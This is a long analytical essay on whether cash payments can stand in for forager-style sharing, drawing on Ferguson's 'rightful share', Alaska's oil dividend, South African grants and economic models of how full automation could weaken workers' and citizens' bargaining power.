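By the time Ferguson published *Give a Man a Fish* in 2015, governments across southern Africa were giving out cash on a large scale. South Africa's grants, mainly for old people, disabled people and those looking after children, reached 30% of the population, according to BIEN, a network that promotes discussion of basic income. Almost half of all households received one. The book's title refers to the proverb about teaching a man to fish instead of giving him a fish. Ferguson replied that where there are no jobs, teaching a man to fish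 produces an unemployed fisherman, as Katharine McKinnon puts it in Antipode's *Book Review Symposium* (2017).

The South African grants depend on age, disability or caring for a child, so they reach families in which nobody has ever had a formal job. They offer almost nothing to working-age men who aren't disabled. Ferguson thought officials were still designing programmes as if men had wages, which had not been true in the region for a long time. A basic income would cover these men too.

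Ferguson applied Woodburn's distinction between sharing and gift-giving to welfare. People may feel insulted by a gift of money they cannot return, but they would not be insulted if the money were already theirs. His example comes from Roy Grinker's work on foragers and farmers in Central Africa. Each forager family belongs to the same "house" as a particular farming family, and the two pool their food and divide it as common property. This looks like barter because the foragers bring meat to a village and leave with crops.

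The example shows that people can pass food between families without thinking of it as a trade or a gift. But both families contribute something. A grant recipient who contributes nothing needs some other reason to count as part of the house.

Ferguson found an argument for a share as a right in Peter Kropotkin, the Russian anarchist. Workers today produce as much as they do largely because earlier generations left them roads, machines and knowledge. No living person made all of this, so Ferguson treated the entire productive system as a common inheritance in which everyone has a share. However, some of those machines have owners who built or bought them, and the law protects their title. Kropotkin's point is a good reason to think that part of the output belongs to everyone, but it doesn't establish how large that part is or provide a way to collect it.

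Ferguson had a better answer to the complaint that money without work ruins people. He cited the writer Matt Bruenig, who noted that about 30% of American income already goes to owners as interest, rent and dividends. By Bruenig's count, the average member of the richest 1% receives 7.5 times the country's average income this way, and few people worry that it harms their character.

He was also unconvinced by the fear of dependence, which Devpolicy's *Social welfare schemes* (2015) describes as an almost instinctive objection among development workers. Even a miner who seems independent relies on the mine staying open. A poor person with a little cash can take a taxi across town on business or contribute to a funeral, and so take a more active part in the network of relatives and neighbours that poor households depend on. This argument addresses the idea that depending on others is shameful,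 but leaves open whether people work less when they receive money without conditions.

In his response to the reviewers, Ferguson described the rightful share as one of several ideas that people already hold about such payments, and he included campaigners for a basic income in Namibia among his examples. Others think of the nation as a family, with the state as a parent who must look after needy children, or appeal to Christian duty. These ideas have different consequences, because a parent may decide what a child needs, but shareholders are owed their dividends however they behave. Ferguson admitted that researchers knew a lot about how people spent their grants and very little about what they thought the grants were. His argument needs that evidence, because a share that recipients regard as charity is easier to take away.

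### The freedom to feed oneself

Foragers' direct access to food, like their sharing, could support the case for a cash payment. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who uses anthropology to defend basic income, has written about this access. McCall and Widerquist distinguish weak from strong egalitarianism. In the weak kind, nobody has much more wealth or power than anyone else, but people put little pressure on each other to share. They trace the strong kind to the risk of hunger, and it is found among people such as the Ju/'hoansi, who enforce sharing strictly and hold rituals to relieve the tension this causes. Weak egalitarianism may require only that people can change groups and that everyone has access to food and weapons.

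If that is right, one can argue for a cash payment without assuming that people like to share. A Hadza man who quarrels with his neighbours can leave and feed himself, because nobody can keep him off the land. A person who owns nothing in a country where all the land is owned must work for an owner or ask for help. A basic income would then be compensation for being shut out of the land, and it would have to be large enough to live on without depending on an owner.

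Under this argument, the people who keep others off the resources owe the money. Ferguson's appeal to a common inheritance is less clear about who owes it. But the Hadza man still has to find his own food, so the comparison strictly supports giving everyone land and tools. Cash is a reasonable substitute in a crowded country, where there isn't enough good land for every household to live on.

### Does it matter who is there?

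Someone has to decide who counts as an owner, and every list of owners leaves people out. Ferguson said that most of the poorest people in South Africa were Mozambicans and Zimbabweans, not citizens, so a grant for citizens would miss them. That led him to a second basis for sharing, which he called presence. In *Presence and Social Obligation* (2021), he argues that the duty to share has always depended on being "here" as well as on membership.

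Ferguson took the word "presence" from research on demand sharing, in which whoever is there when the meat arrives has a claim to some. He saw something similar in the cities of southern Africa, as Duvoux (2024) explains in a review, *James Ferguson, Presence and Social Obligation*. Migrants without papers manage, with difficulty, to get access to running water and toilets. They have no legal right to these services, but they live there, and others have to deal with that. Ferguson compared this to a full minibus in which passengers squeeze up to let one more person in because that person is there, even if they don't feel generous.

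Several officials at South Africa's social development ministry took the same practical view, telling Ferguson they would rather not worry about citizenship, which is hard to establish. States often serve non-citizens to keep children off the streets and stop epidemics from spreading.

These examples support a claim to services much better than a claim to cash. If the people next door have no clean water, their illness may spread to me, so I have a selfish reason to want them connected to a supply. Their lack of money threatens me far less. Ferguson himself called a politics based on presence more aspirational than actual, and said that governments still relied heavily on national membership when they gave out money.

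The small size of foraging groups is also a problem. The anthropologist Nurit Bird-David (2019), in the first chapter of Lavi and Friesem's edited collection on sharing, argues that researchers have written about foragers as "people" or "individuals" and so hidden how few of them there were and how closely they were related. The South Indian hamlet where she lived among the Nayaka had 26 residents, 12 of them children. Nearly all were close relatives, and their word for themselves meant "us, our relatives". She admits that her own articles left these facts out for decades.

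Bird-David finds the same gap in a famous account of Ju/'hoan meat sharing by Lorna Marshall, who lived with them in the 1950s. The four hunters were a man, his brother, his wife's brother and his sister's husband. They spent eight days finding and wounding an eland, three days tracking it and two carrying the meat home, where about a hundred people received some. Marshall could easily trace how 94 of the hundred were related, but when she described general patterns, she called the relatives "men" and "hunters".

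Widlok argued that forager sharing depends on presence. Bird-David agrees, but replies that a person can be present to only a limited number of others. People have to be close enough to see the meat and hear someone remark that they have none. In *Us, Relatives*, she calls the wider habit of ignoring population size "scalar blindness".

Widlok himself reports a similar limit in local exchange schemes in rich countries, whose members trade skills and favours without money. Even with detailed records, these schemes seem to work only while they are small enough for members to trust one another. They are closer to barter than to sharing, but if neighbours who keep accounts run into this limit, people who share without keeping accounts probably will too.

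Ferguson seems never to have answered Bird-David directly. In 2015 he had asked what presence would look like on the scale of a nation, and said he was still thinking about it. His later work contains two partial answers. One is that strangers in a city already share pipes, streets and diseases. The other is that people can make distant strangers present by tracing how they depend on those strangers. Duvoux describes Ferguson's example of a university seminar whose members eat salad for lunch and could follow the lettuce back to the informal farm workers who grew it.

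The first answer is sound but applies mainly to services. The second gives the diners a reason to care about the farm workers, but they face no pressure to act on it because the workers aren't in the room. Bird-David's objection therefore holds for the part of demand sharing that makes people give. A large society can still accept that its members are owed a share, but it has to get the money to them by other means.

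Duvoux adds that becoming visible can backfire for migrants, because citizens who notice them receiving something may demand that the state limit it to citizens. Ferguson did not allow for this risk, though he knew that jobs cause the same trouble. He told Loher and colleagues that the worst recent violence against foreigners in South Africa came from people who believed migrants were taking their work.

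### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since the early 1980s, and Ferguson cited it as an American version of universal income support. The state has saved part of its oil wealth in a fund worth $83 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and every autumn it sends the same amount to each eligible resident, including children. Fortune describes a mother who expected to pay a $2,600 bill from her own dividend and those of her two sons, and to have some money left over for the boys.

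Nearly 600,000 people qualified for Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend in 2026, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), which reproduces a release from the governor's office. Some people spend the money on tyres or a winter holiday, while for others it is a vital supplement because groceries, fuel and internet access can be very expensive in Alaska. *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026) reports that one financial adviser suggested saving a third, spending a third and splurging with the rest.

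State law contains a formula for the dividend. Until 2016 officials applied it, and nobody knew the exact amount until they had counted the eligible applicants. Then oil prices fell, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of that year's dividend. The Legislature has chosen the amount ever since, as Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?*, an article on a local opinion site, recounts. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) describes how the yearly announcement, once a celebration, shrank to a press release on a Friday afternoon. These are some of the amounts:

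| Year | Paid to each person | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Over $2,000 | Officials, using the formula |
| 2016 | Half the formula amount | The governor, by veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | The Legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 for energy costs | The Legislature |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | The Legislature |

In 2025 the formula would have given each person about $3,900, the amount Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed. For 600,000 people that would have cost $2.34 billion, or 2.8% of the fund. The Legislature's $1,000 dividend cost $600 million, or 0.7%. The $1.74 billion difference equaled almost 30% of the $5.9 billion state budget, and the state expected much lower oil revenue that year. Lawmakers were already cutting services. Paying the full dividend would have meant much deeper cuts, new taxes or a larger withdrawal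 from the fund.

The rules make it easier to cut the dividend than to restore it. The governor may reduce or strike a budget item but may not raise one, as Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD* (2025) explains. Dunleavy could have cut the $1,000 but could not restore the $3,900. The same report says the size of the dividend, a source of conflict in earlier years, was not contentious among budget negotiators in 2025.

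The dividend still seems to matter at elections. Must Read Alaska observes that it has recently been higher in election years, and the figures for 2024 to 2026 fit that pattern, with elections in 2024 and 2026. But three years is a small sample, and changes in oil revenue could also explain the differences. In April 2026 the Alaska House voted for $1,500, as KMXT reported in *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The two chambers then settled on $1,000, plus $200 from unexpected oil revenue, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

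This record supports Ferguson's case only in part. A state can pay hundreds of thousands of strangers equal amounts for decades because they live there, without requiring them to prove need or show gratitude. But legislators have treated the payment as one budget item among others, so in practice Alaskans have a right to equal payments but not to any particular amount.

Maliha Safri, one of Ferguson's reviewers, feared that cash payments would become an excuse to close public services, which some American libertarians want a basic income to replace. Ferguson answered that no supporter he had met in southern Africa wanted this, and that giving someone health care is no reason to cut off their water. Alaska had to weigh its dividend against public services, and it mostly cut the dividend. Cash is probably more likely to be cut than schools wherever both come out of the same limited budget,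 because schools have staff and parents who will complain at once.

### What takes the place of the camp

People in a foraging camp can see who is there to share the meat, but a state needs a list of recipients. Alaskans apply for their payments every year. South Africans register with a government agency and collect their money with a card that checks their fingerprints or other bodily features. People may wait a long time for officials to approve them, and those who cannot prove who they are may get nothing.

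Safri asked why the rich should receive a basic income. Ferguson replied, partly on practical grounds, that a means test works only if the state knows what people earn, and in much of the world it does not. With a universal payment, officials need to know only that a person exists and hasn't already been paid.

The list is useless unless somebody can make the payer pay. In the camp, the person with a claim confronts the person with the meat. A government stands between taxpayers and recipients, and it may keep some of the money or attach conditions to it. Widlok thinks taxation can be a form of sharing when it gives poorer citizens access to collective wealth, but he warns that the intermediary may abuse its position. Income management in the Northern Territory is an example.

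Governments also have to collect the money before sharing it. Katherine Gibson, another reviewer, points out that companies that avoid tax reduce what there is to share, and that people can make a claim only where a responsible body exists to receive it. Safri doubts that businesses with many workers and narrow profit margins could pay as oil companies did in Alaska. The state's largest dividend up to the time she wrote came in 2008, when it added a one-off rebate from higher taxes on oil companies.

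Recipients also have to defend the payment politically. Ferguson saw some evidence that even small grants make people more demanding, because those who had expected nothing from the state now have a claim worth protecting. South Africans protest about poor public services almost daily, which he took as a sign that they expect the state to deliver. He added that cash could also quieten people, and that researchers would have to find out which effect occurred.

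The Ju/'hoansi of Nyae Nyae, whose conservancy pays every member the same yearly benefit, can drive out a manager they distrust because they all know him. An Alaskan voter has one vote among hundreds of thousands, and legislators decide many things besides the dividend. In 2025 an Alaskan family of three received $8,700 less than the dividend formula would have given them, and the legislators who set the amount could defend it by citing spending on schools and roads.

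Where recipients have few votes, the payer can stop payments much faster. In January 2026 the Trump administration froze $10 billion of federal money for cash assistance, child care and social services in five states led by Democrats, calling the freeze a response to fraud. *Being Here*, a sharply critical note by Ferguson's publisher, Prickly Paradigm Press, uses the case to argue that living together creates obligations whether or not a government acknowledges them. That may be true morally, but it did not prevent the states from losing access to the money.

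A share of money also differs from a share of meat because its value depends on prices. A forager who receives a piece of an eland has the food itself, but a seller can take back part of the value of a cash payment by raising a price. Safri gives the example of Daraprim, a medicine whose American owner raised the price from $13.50 to $750 a pill. Alaska's 2026 payment would have bought 88 pills at the old price and one at the new. Sellers can do this only where buyers have no alternative, so the danger is greatest for things such as patented medicines and housing in crowded cities.

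Cash has an advantage over meat, however, because people can pool and invest it. Gibson suggests that recipients of a basic income might do this to start a cooperative or a small business. Ferguson thought a pilot scheme in Namibia offered some evidence of this, but warned that cash can cause jealousy and conflict as easily as cooperation. Given how the Ju/'hoansi have handled their own pay, a public payment that reaches everyone equally should cause less trouble than a salary that reaches a few, since nobody has to ask a neighbour for a share.

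Neither the Alaskan nor the South African scheme comes close to replacing wages. Alaska's $1,200 a year is $100 a month. Paying each of 600,000 residents $20,000 a year would cost $12 billion a year, about a seventh of the fund, so the fund would soon run out. Sophie Oldfield, a third reviewer, notes that South Africa's grants are also too small to replace an income, though many families survive on them. Governments pay for both schemes out of economies in which people still do most of the work, and recipients can usually add the money to their own wages or a relative's.

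## Which conditions that made sharing work would an automated economy lack?

Alaska and South Africa can pay strangers because a government collects the money first. A Hadza hunter gives up meat without a government. He cannot eat the whole carcass before it rots, he will soon need other people's meat, and he will meet the same few dozen people tomorrow. The others can see the carcass, and they can leave him or shoot him with a poisoned arrow. How many of these conditions would last depends on how far automation goes. Under partial automation, machines do many jobs but owners still need people for the rest, while under full automation owners need nobody's work.

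### Mutual need

A hunter needed his neighbours' meat on days when he caught nothing. Owners of machines can protect themselves against bad luck by spreading their money across hundreds of companies and buying insurance from other owners, without involving people who own nothing.

Owners depend on workers mainly for their labor. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a day and owners need workers for 60 of them. Owners would then lose 60 units a day in a strike, and would give up a good deal to end it. If they needed workers for only 5 units, workers could not win an extra 10 units a day by striking, because owners would lose less by letting the strike go on forever. Under full automation, a strike would not reduce output at all.

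This arithmetic holds only if the other 95 units are still produced. If the few remaining workers run the power stations, they can stop all production by striking, so they can bargain for a lot. Partial automation can therefore give some workers more bargaining power, but they may not use it to help people who have lost their jobs to machines.

The economists Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which it takes labour to build AI. Their workers fall into three groups:

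- AI can replace some workers, such as those in customer service and routine coding. Their wages fall as AI becomes more productive, even though total output rises.
- Engineers and researchers who build AI are also useful elsewhere, so employers compete for them. Their wages grow faster than output.
- Doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but does not replace see their wages grow in line with output.

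Automation increases output, so a government could tax the AI builders and pay the replaced workers enough to leave everyone better off. But those workers have lost their bargaining power, so they would need to win these payments through politics. Jackson and Kanik's model applies only to partial automation, because it assumes that AI always needs human builders.

Office workers may lose their bargaining power before manual workers do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that a shortage of robots could benefit manual workers for a while, because physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. Wages may also be a poor warning of this loss of power. In one simplified projection, from a 2025 paper on how people could lose influence to AI, wages rise while machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. In that case,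 workers would seem to be doing well shortly before they lost most of their power to strike.

Owners would not need everyone else as customers if they had other uses for what their factories produce. Suppose owners pay 100 in tax, and the people who receive it spend it at the owners' shops. The owners get their 100 back only by handing over goods worth 100, which they could have kept or traded among themselves. Funding customers this way does help owners as a group when factories would otherwise stand idle, as in a recession.

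### Governments that do not need their people

The paper with that wage projection, *Gradual Disempowerment* by the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that governments, like employers, look after people partly because they need them. Governments have relied on citizens to run the economy, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave even rulers who cared little for the public a reason to build schools and extend rights. Kulveit and colleagues think that this reliance may matter more than voting and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

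If machines did the work, most tax revenue would come from AI companies. People could still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. People could lose influence without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets faster machines decide, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals.

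Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. People might stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while losing their say over what the economy produces. Or AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities. The second result matters for any scheme that pays people in cash, since a payment that grows by half buys less food if food prices double.

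*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this take uninterrupted technical progress for granted. That is a fair reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but it does not affect the claim about what governments would do if machines replaced most workers.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of that claim, because their rulers get most of their money without relying on the population's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite these countries as evidence that rulers who need less tax from their citizens become less answerable to them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) shows that such rulers can treat their citizens very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both were very poor when their long-serving autocrats took power. Oman's government expanded public services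 quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept control of the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog attribute such generosity to fear. When rulers faced organised mass movements that wanted to take over the central government, they provided welfare to reduce support for the rebels. Oil money let them pay for both soldiers and schools. In the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries without one. Separatist movements did not have this effect.

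*Position* (2026), which uses the disempowerment argument to support a tax on AI use, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog's figures contradict this. Oman is more useful as an example of a state whose rulers didn't need people's work but paid for their welfare anyway, because people could threaten them.

### Force

Poisoned arrows helped keep the Hadza equal, but modern governments have far better weapons than their citizens, so this check on power disappeared long before AI. A weaker check remains because soldiers and police are people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the population its security forces come from, since those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders.

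Automated weapons and policing could remove these limits. Surveillance might also let a government find the organisers of a protest before it starts. *Automation and political power*, a forum post, argues that rulers who need nobody to carry out their orders could repress people with impunity. Under partial automation, they would still need technicians and some officers, whose refusal to obey would still limit them somewhat.

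Whether owners would want to repress people is a separate question. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, study it with an economic model in which a government acts for the owners and workers may revolt. Workers have to judge how many others will join in, because a revolt succeeds only if enough of them do. If it succeeds, the owners lose their capital for good. Without any policy to prevent revolt, the chance that the regime survives is

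chance of survival = (1/β) × (labour share ÷ capital share)

where β (beta) measures how rewarding a successful revolt would be to workers. If β is 3 and the labour share is 60%, the chance is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ 3, or 50%. If automation cuts the labour share to 20%, it is (20 ÷ 80) ÷ 3, or about 8%.

The government can respond by taxing output to pay for public services, which workers would lose if they revolted. It can also pay for repression. As automation advances, keeping workers from revolting takes increasing redistribution, whereas repression costs a fixed share of output.

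In one of the paper's illustrations, owners choose repression over redistribution by a narrow margin once machines do everything. Under redistribution, they pay half of output in tax and the regime has about a 62% chance of surviving, so they can expect to keep 31% of output. Repression takes 65% of output but fails only 5% of the time, so they can expect to keep 33%.

If the country starts as a democracy, the owners compare the tax they pay with what they could keep after a coup. The first row of this table uses the same numbers, and the other rows change only the cost of repression.

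| Cost of repression, as a share of output | What owners can expect to keep under repression | Highest tax rate they would accept without a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 33% | 67% |
| 40% | 57% | 43% |
| 20% | 76% | 24% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% |

Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI could make repression cheaper, which would move a country down this table. They find that an economy that keeps accumulating capital ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak.

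This result is theoretical, and the paper's historical examples are mixed. When Mexican miners feared losing their jobs to machines, the state repressed them, but American officials responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. The model also assumes that the reward for revolt grows with the owners' income, so workers become harder to satisfy as owners get richer, however well the workers live. If people revolt mainly because they are hungry, a modest payment would prevent revolt at any level of automation, and repression would waste money. Oman's rulers could also have used repression, but they chose to pay for welfare.

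But they faced people who could fight. If machines made revolt impossible at almost no cost, owners would have no selfish reason to pay for welfare.

### Exit

A Hadza who disliked a camp could walk to another and feed himself there. In the simulation of mobile hunters, leaving was enough to stop free riders from ruining everyone. Workers today have a weaker version of this option, since they can leave an employer but must find another.

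Partial automation makes leaving a job less useful to some workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers replaced by AI move into lower-paid tasks that AI does not do, rather than becoming unemployed. Under full automation, every employer would have machines that did the job more cheaply, so a worker who quit would have nowhere better to go, and few people own enough land to feed themselves. Workers might move to a country with more generous payments, but a government that does not need workers has less reason to let them in, because each newcomer is one more person to pay.

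In an automated economy, an investor could avoid high taxes by putting the next data centre in another country, whereas a hunter who walked out of camp left the carcass behind. If an investment earns 10 a year, its owner keeps 8 where the tax is 20% and 6 where it is 40%. Acemoglu and colleagues mention secret investment abroad as one possible reason why even a democracy cannot tax owners as heavily as it likes.

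Existing data centres are much harder to move than money. Building a new one takes land and electricity, so a country with plenty of both can charge for access to them. That gives its government some bargaining power, though its people benefit only if the government passes on the money.

### Hiding and guarding wealth

Cash is easier to hide from neighbours than a zebra carcass, and other modern wealth is easier still, since few people know what shares the family next door owns. But tax offices can see much of this wealth in company accounts, share registers and land records. Nobody can hide a building that uses as much electricity as a town, such as a data centre, though its owner may be able to report the profits in another country.

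Governments can see wages more easily than most other income, because employers report them and often deduct the tax before paying. If income moves from wages to profits, governments will see less of it, even if automation is only partial. Better software could help officials trace profits, but it could also help them watch the people who receive payments.

Some parts of AI capital are easier to defend than others. Data centres and chip factories are concentrated and productive all year round, like a good stretch of salmon river, so keeping others out is worth the effort. People can also own and guard energy, land, minerals and computing infrastructure, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists among the things that could stay scarce even when machines can do most intellectual work.

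Computing time does resemble meat in that nobody can store it. An hour when a chip is idle is lost, so an owner with spare capacity could let others use it for little more than the cost of electricity. But a data centre's owner can limit the surplus by building only as much capacity as paying customers will use, whereas a hunter cannot choose the size of a zebra.

Once a company has trained an AI model, anyone with a copy can run it without leaving less for anyone else. Most leading companies keep their models secret and sell access to them. Others release the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, for anyone to download. Once enough people have copies, the company cannot take the model back.

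Open weights therefore make the model hard to guard, but not the machines that run it. Suppose a day of work by AI costs a customer 100, of which 30 pays for using the model and 70 for chips and electricity. A free model of equal quality would cut the price to 70, but the owners of the chips and power stations would still collect their 70, and someone with no money still could not buy the work. If the model's owner had little competition and charged 300, a free alternative would lower the price much more.

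Competition of this kind has mixed effects on workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI sells less of it at a higher price, which lowers total output but also makes the wages of replaceable workers fall less. Open weights could therefore make AI cheaper for everyone while speeding up the loss of some people's wages.

In a reply to a comment on *Automation and political power*, the post's author is undecided about open models, calling them necessary for independence from the companies that sell AI but worrying about giving many people control of dangerous systems. Open models therefore matter for the use of force as well as for income, since a model that helps a community resist its government could also help someone attack that community.

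Who gets rich from automation does not depend only on who owns scarce things. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, describes where the gains will flow as a hard economic question because the answer depends on conditions in several markets. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition may pass most of the gains to customers through lower prices, and owners of scarce land or energy may gain more than the AI companies do. Lower prices would help people with some income, but someone with no income would still need a payment from elsewhere.

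### Small numbers

In a foraging camp, the person who asks for meat and the person who has it may live together for years. In an automated economy, owners and people without property may never meet, and neither knows whether the other has behaved well.

Large numbers also make it hard for those without property to act together. Members of a band can learn through gossip whether enough of them agree to act against a powerful man. Workers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model cannot find this out, so some stay at home because they expect others to.

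Owners could find it easier to work together, since there are only a few large AI companies. An online reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that only dozens of people control the leading companies and the governments of the dominant countries. It argues that these people deal with each other repeatedly, so they could cooperate to keep competition from pushing them all out of power. If so, the small numbers and repeated dealings that once helped a whole camp restrain a powerful man would help the powerful cooperate, whether or not they chose to share.

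### Voters, courts and taxes

The same reply accepts that people would stop earning wages but disputes that humans as a whole would lose economic power. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital, and governments could tax any income AI systems did earn. The danger then is that a small group of humans gains extreme power. This is a strong answer to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to people who own no capital, and they are the ones who would need a share.

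*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. But people's bargaining power might shrink during that time. Workers are in a better position to ask for a lasting share when a strike threatens 60 units of output than when it threatens 5.

*How to Count AIs* stresses that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Rich democracies already use votes, taxes and courts to move money between strangers, and much of it goes to retired people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people can vote, and they can go to court if they don't receive the pension they are legally owed. These transfers are probably the best evidence that people can keep a share after their work has lost its value.

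Pensions also depend on conditions that full automation would remove. Workers pay many of the taxes that fund pensions, and they accept this partly because they have old parents and expect to retire themselves. Foragers had the same reasons to feed the old. Under full automation, owners would pay most of the tax, and few of them could expect to need a pension. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and legislators can change the law that courts apply.

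Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution through the state creates another dependence, because a government can put pressure on citizens who live on its payments. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep their cooperation. Taxing AI to replace wages could therefore solve the income problem while making people more vulnerable to a bad government.

Voters might use their power earlier, to slow automation. Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, model a society in which each person's preferred level of automation depends on how much of their income comes from work rather than capital. Where wealth is more concentrated than labour, the typical voter relies more on wages, so one person, one vote leads to less automation than the market would produce. That could preserve workers' bargaining power for longer, but output would be lower, and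 the slowdown would be harder to sustain if other countries automated faster.

Votes may not count equally either. In the game-theoretic model in *Automation and redistribution*, firms and workers compete over how to divide output, and automation changes how much political action each side takes, with the effect depending on the type of automation. A country could therefore keep the same elections while the relative influence of firms and workers changed.

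### Work that people still value

People may also keep paying for work because a human does it. Some parents will want a human teacher even if a machine teaches better, and an audience may care that a singer is a person. Ruan includes human attention, care and positional goods among the things likely to remain scarce. A portrait by a famous artist may be worth more because machines can make portraits for almost nothing.

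If people still worked as performers, teachers and carers, automation would not be complete, and owners and workers would still need each other to some extent. If owners spent 5% of their income on this work, a strike would threaten something they could not replace with machines. But most people would have to earn their living from that 5%, or from customers who themselves relied on payments. Famous artists might do very well, while someone with an ordinary voice who needs to pay the rent would have little bargaining power.

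### Cheap generosity

When output is large enough, owners can support everyone at little cost to themselves. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI could raise tax revenue without higher tax rates, which would let governments pay for more services. If national income doubled and the government still collected 30% of it, revenue would double too. This assumes the government can tax profits as easily as wages.

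In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), if the economy is large enough, even very wasteful transfers can turn a household's 50% loss of consumption into a 250% gain. To illustrate with invented numbers, a family's consumption falls from 100 to 50, while the owners' income reaches 12,000 for each such family. A 5% tax on that income raises 600. If half of that is wasted, the family still receives 300 and can consume 350, which is 250% more than the original 100.

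The owners in this example keep 95% of their income, a far larger share than a Hadza hunter keeps of his meat. Losing so little could make them much less willing to fight over the tax, and it would make a coup or a move abroad less worthwhile. A few generous owners could also do a great deal. In the table on repression, owners accept a 10% tax even when repression costs only 5% of output.

Redistribution is easier to win when it costs little, but someone must still have the power to insist on it. Equatorial Guinea's government had as much resource income per person as Oman's but did not provide similar services.

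## Which ways of sharing could work in a large automated economy?

By the summer of 2026, President Trump, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had all suggested ways to share the gains from AI with the public. Their proposals serve some of the same purposes as practices in a foraging camp. Some would give people a share because they are members of society, and others would give them a stake in the source of the wealth or limit the power of its owners.

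### A share by right

A basic income comes closest to a forager's claim on meat, because people would get it without working or proving that they were poor. Its size depends on three numbers:

payment per person = output per person × capital's share × levy

Suppose output is $90,000 per person a year, about the American level today, and automation has raised capital's share of income to 80%. Capital income is then $72,000 per person and labor income is $18,000. A 25% levy on capital income would pay everyone, including children, $18,000 a year. That would double the income of someone who earned $18,000 in wages and owned no capital.

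In practice the levy would have to be higher. Some capital income has to go to replacing worn-out machines. If that took a quarter of it, a 25% levy on the rest would raise only $13,500 a person. Governments also have to pay for schools, hospitals and police, which they now fund largely from taxes on wages. If these services cost 30% of output, or $27,000 a person, funding both them and the $18,000 basic income from capital income alone would take 62.5% of it. The share needed would be somewhat lower, since a basic income would replace some pensions and benefits. At today's output, a decent basic income is possible but expensive. If output doubled, a levy of 12.5% would cover the same $18,000.

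Some of the people who would have to pay support sharing the gains from automation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei suggests that governments should first try to slow job losses, for example with wage insurance and tax breaks for employers who keep their staff. If AI still permanently lowers the demand for labour, he would consider a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Elon Musk wants federal cheques large enough to count as a "universal HIGH INCOME", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Jeff Bezos would instead exempt the lower-earning half of Americans from federal income tax, which would not help people who no longer earn anything.

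In Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), Jay Chaudhary argues on moral grounds that the public should own part of the wealth AI creates, as Alaskans own part of their oil. Chaudhary reasons that future AI systems will increasingly improve themselves, so nobody can claim to have created the resulting wealth. This argument needs more support, because the law already gives a farmer the calves that his cows produce without his help. Chaudhary's stronger point is that companies train these systems on public data and run them partly on publicly funded infrastructure.

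The payment could at first be concentrated on those who need it most. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, recommend this as long as wages remain an important source of income. Once most people need support, there is little point in paying officials to decide who qualifies, and a payment to everyone becomes the better choice.

A payment alone does not narrow the gap between rich and poor. Imagine ten people, one of whom owns all the capital and receives $720,000 a year while the others receive nothing. Giving everyone $18,000 from nowhere would leave the owner $720,000 ahead. If a 25% levy on the owner pays for it, the owner ends up with $558,000 and the others with $18,000, so the gap shrinks to $540,000, or three-quarters of what it was. The choice of tax therefore matters as much as the size of the payment, and governments have several to choose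 from:

- A tax on capital income reaches most of the money in an automated economy, but owners can move their investments abroad or misreport what they earn.
- Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income, according to research cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, so even a tax that took all of it would pay at most $4,500 each.
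- A tax on consumption does not discourage investment, but it falls more heavily on the poor, who spend most of what they have. It would also miss a growing part of output if AI companies used that output to build more machines.
- A token tax charges for the use of AI models, which measure text in units called tokens. Anthropic has mentioned taxes on AI use as a possible way to pay for training workers.

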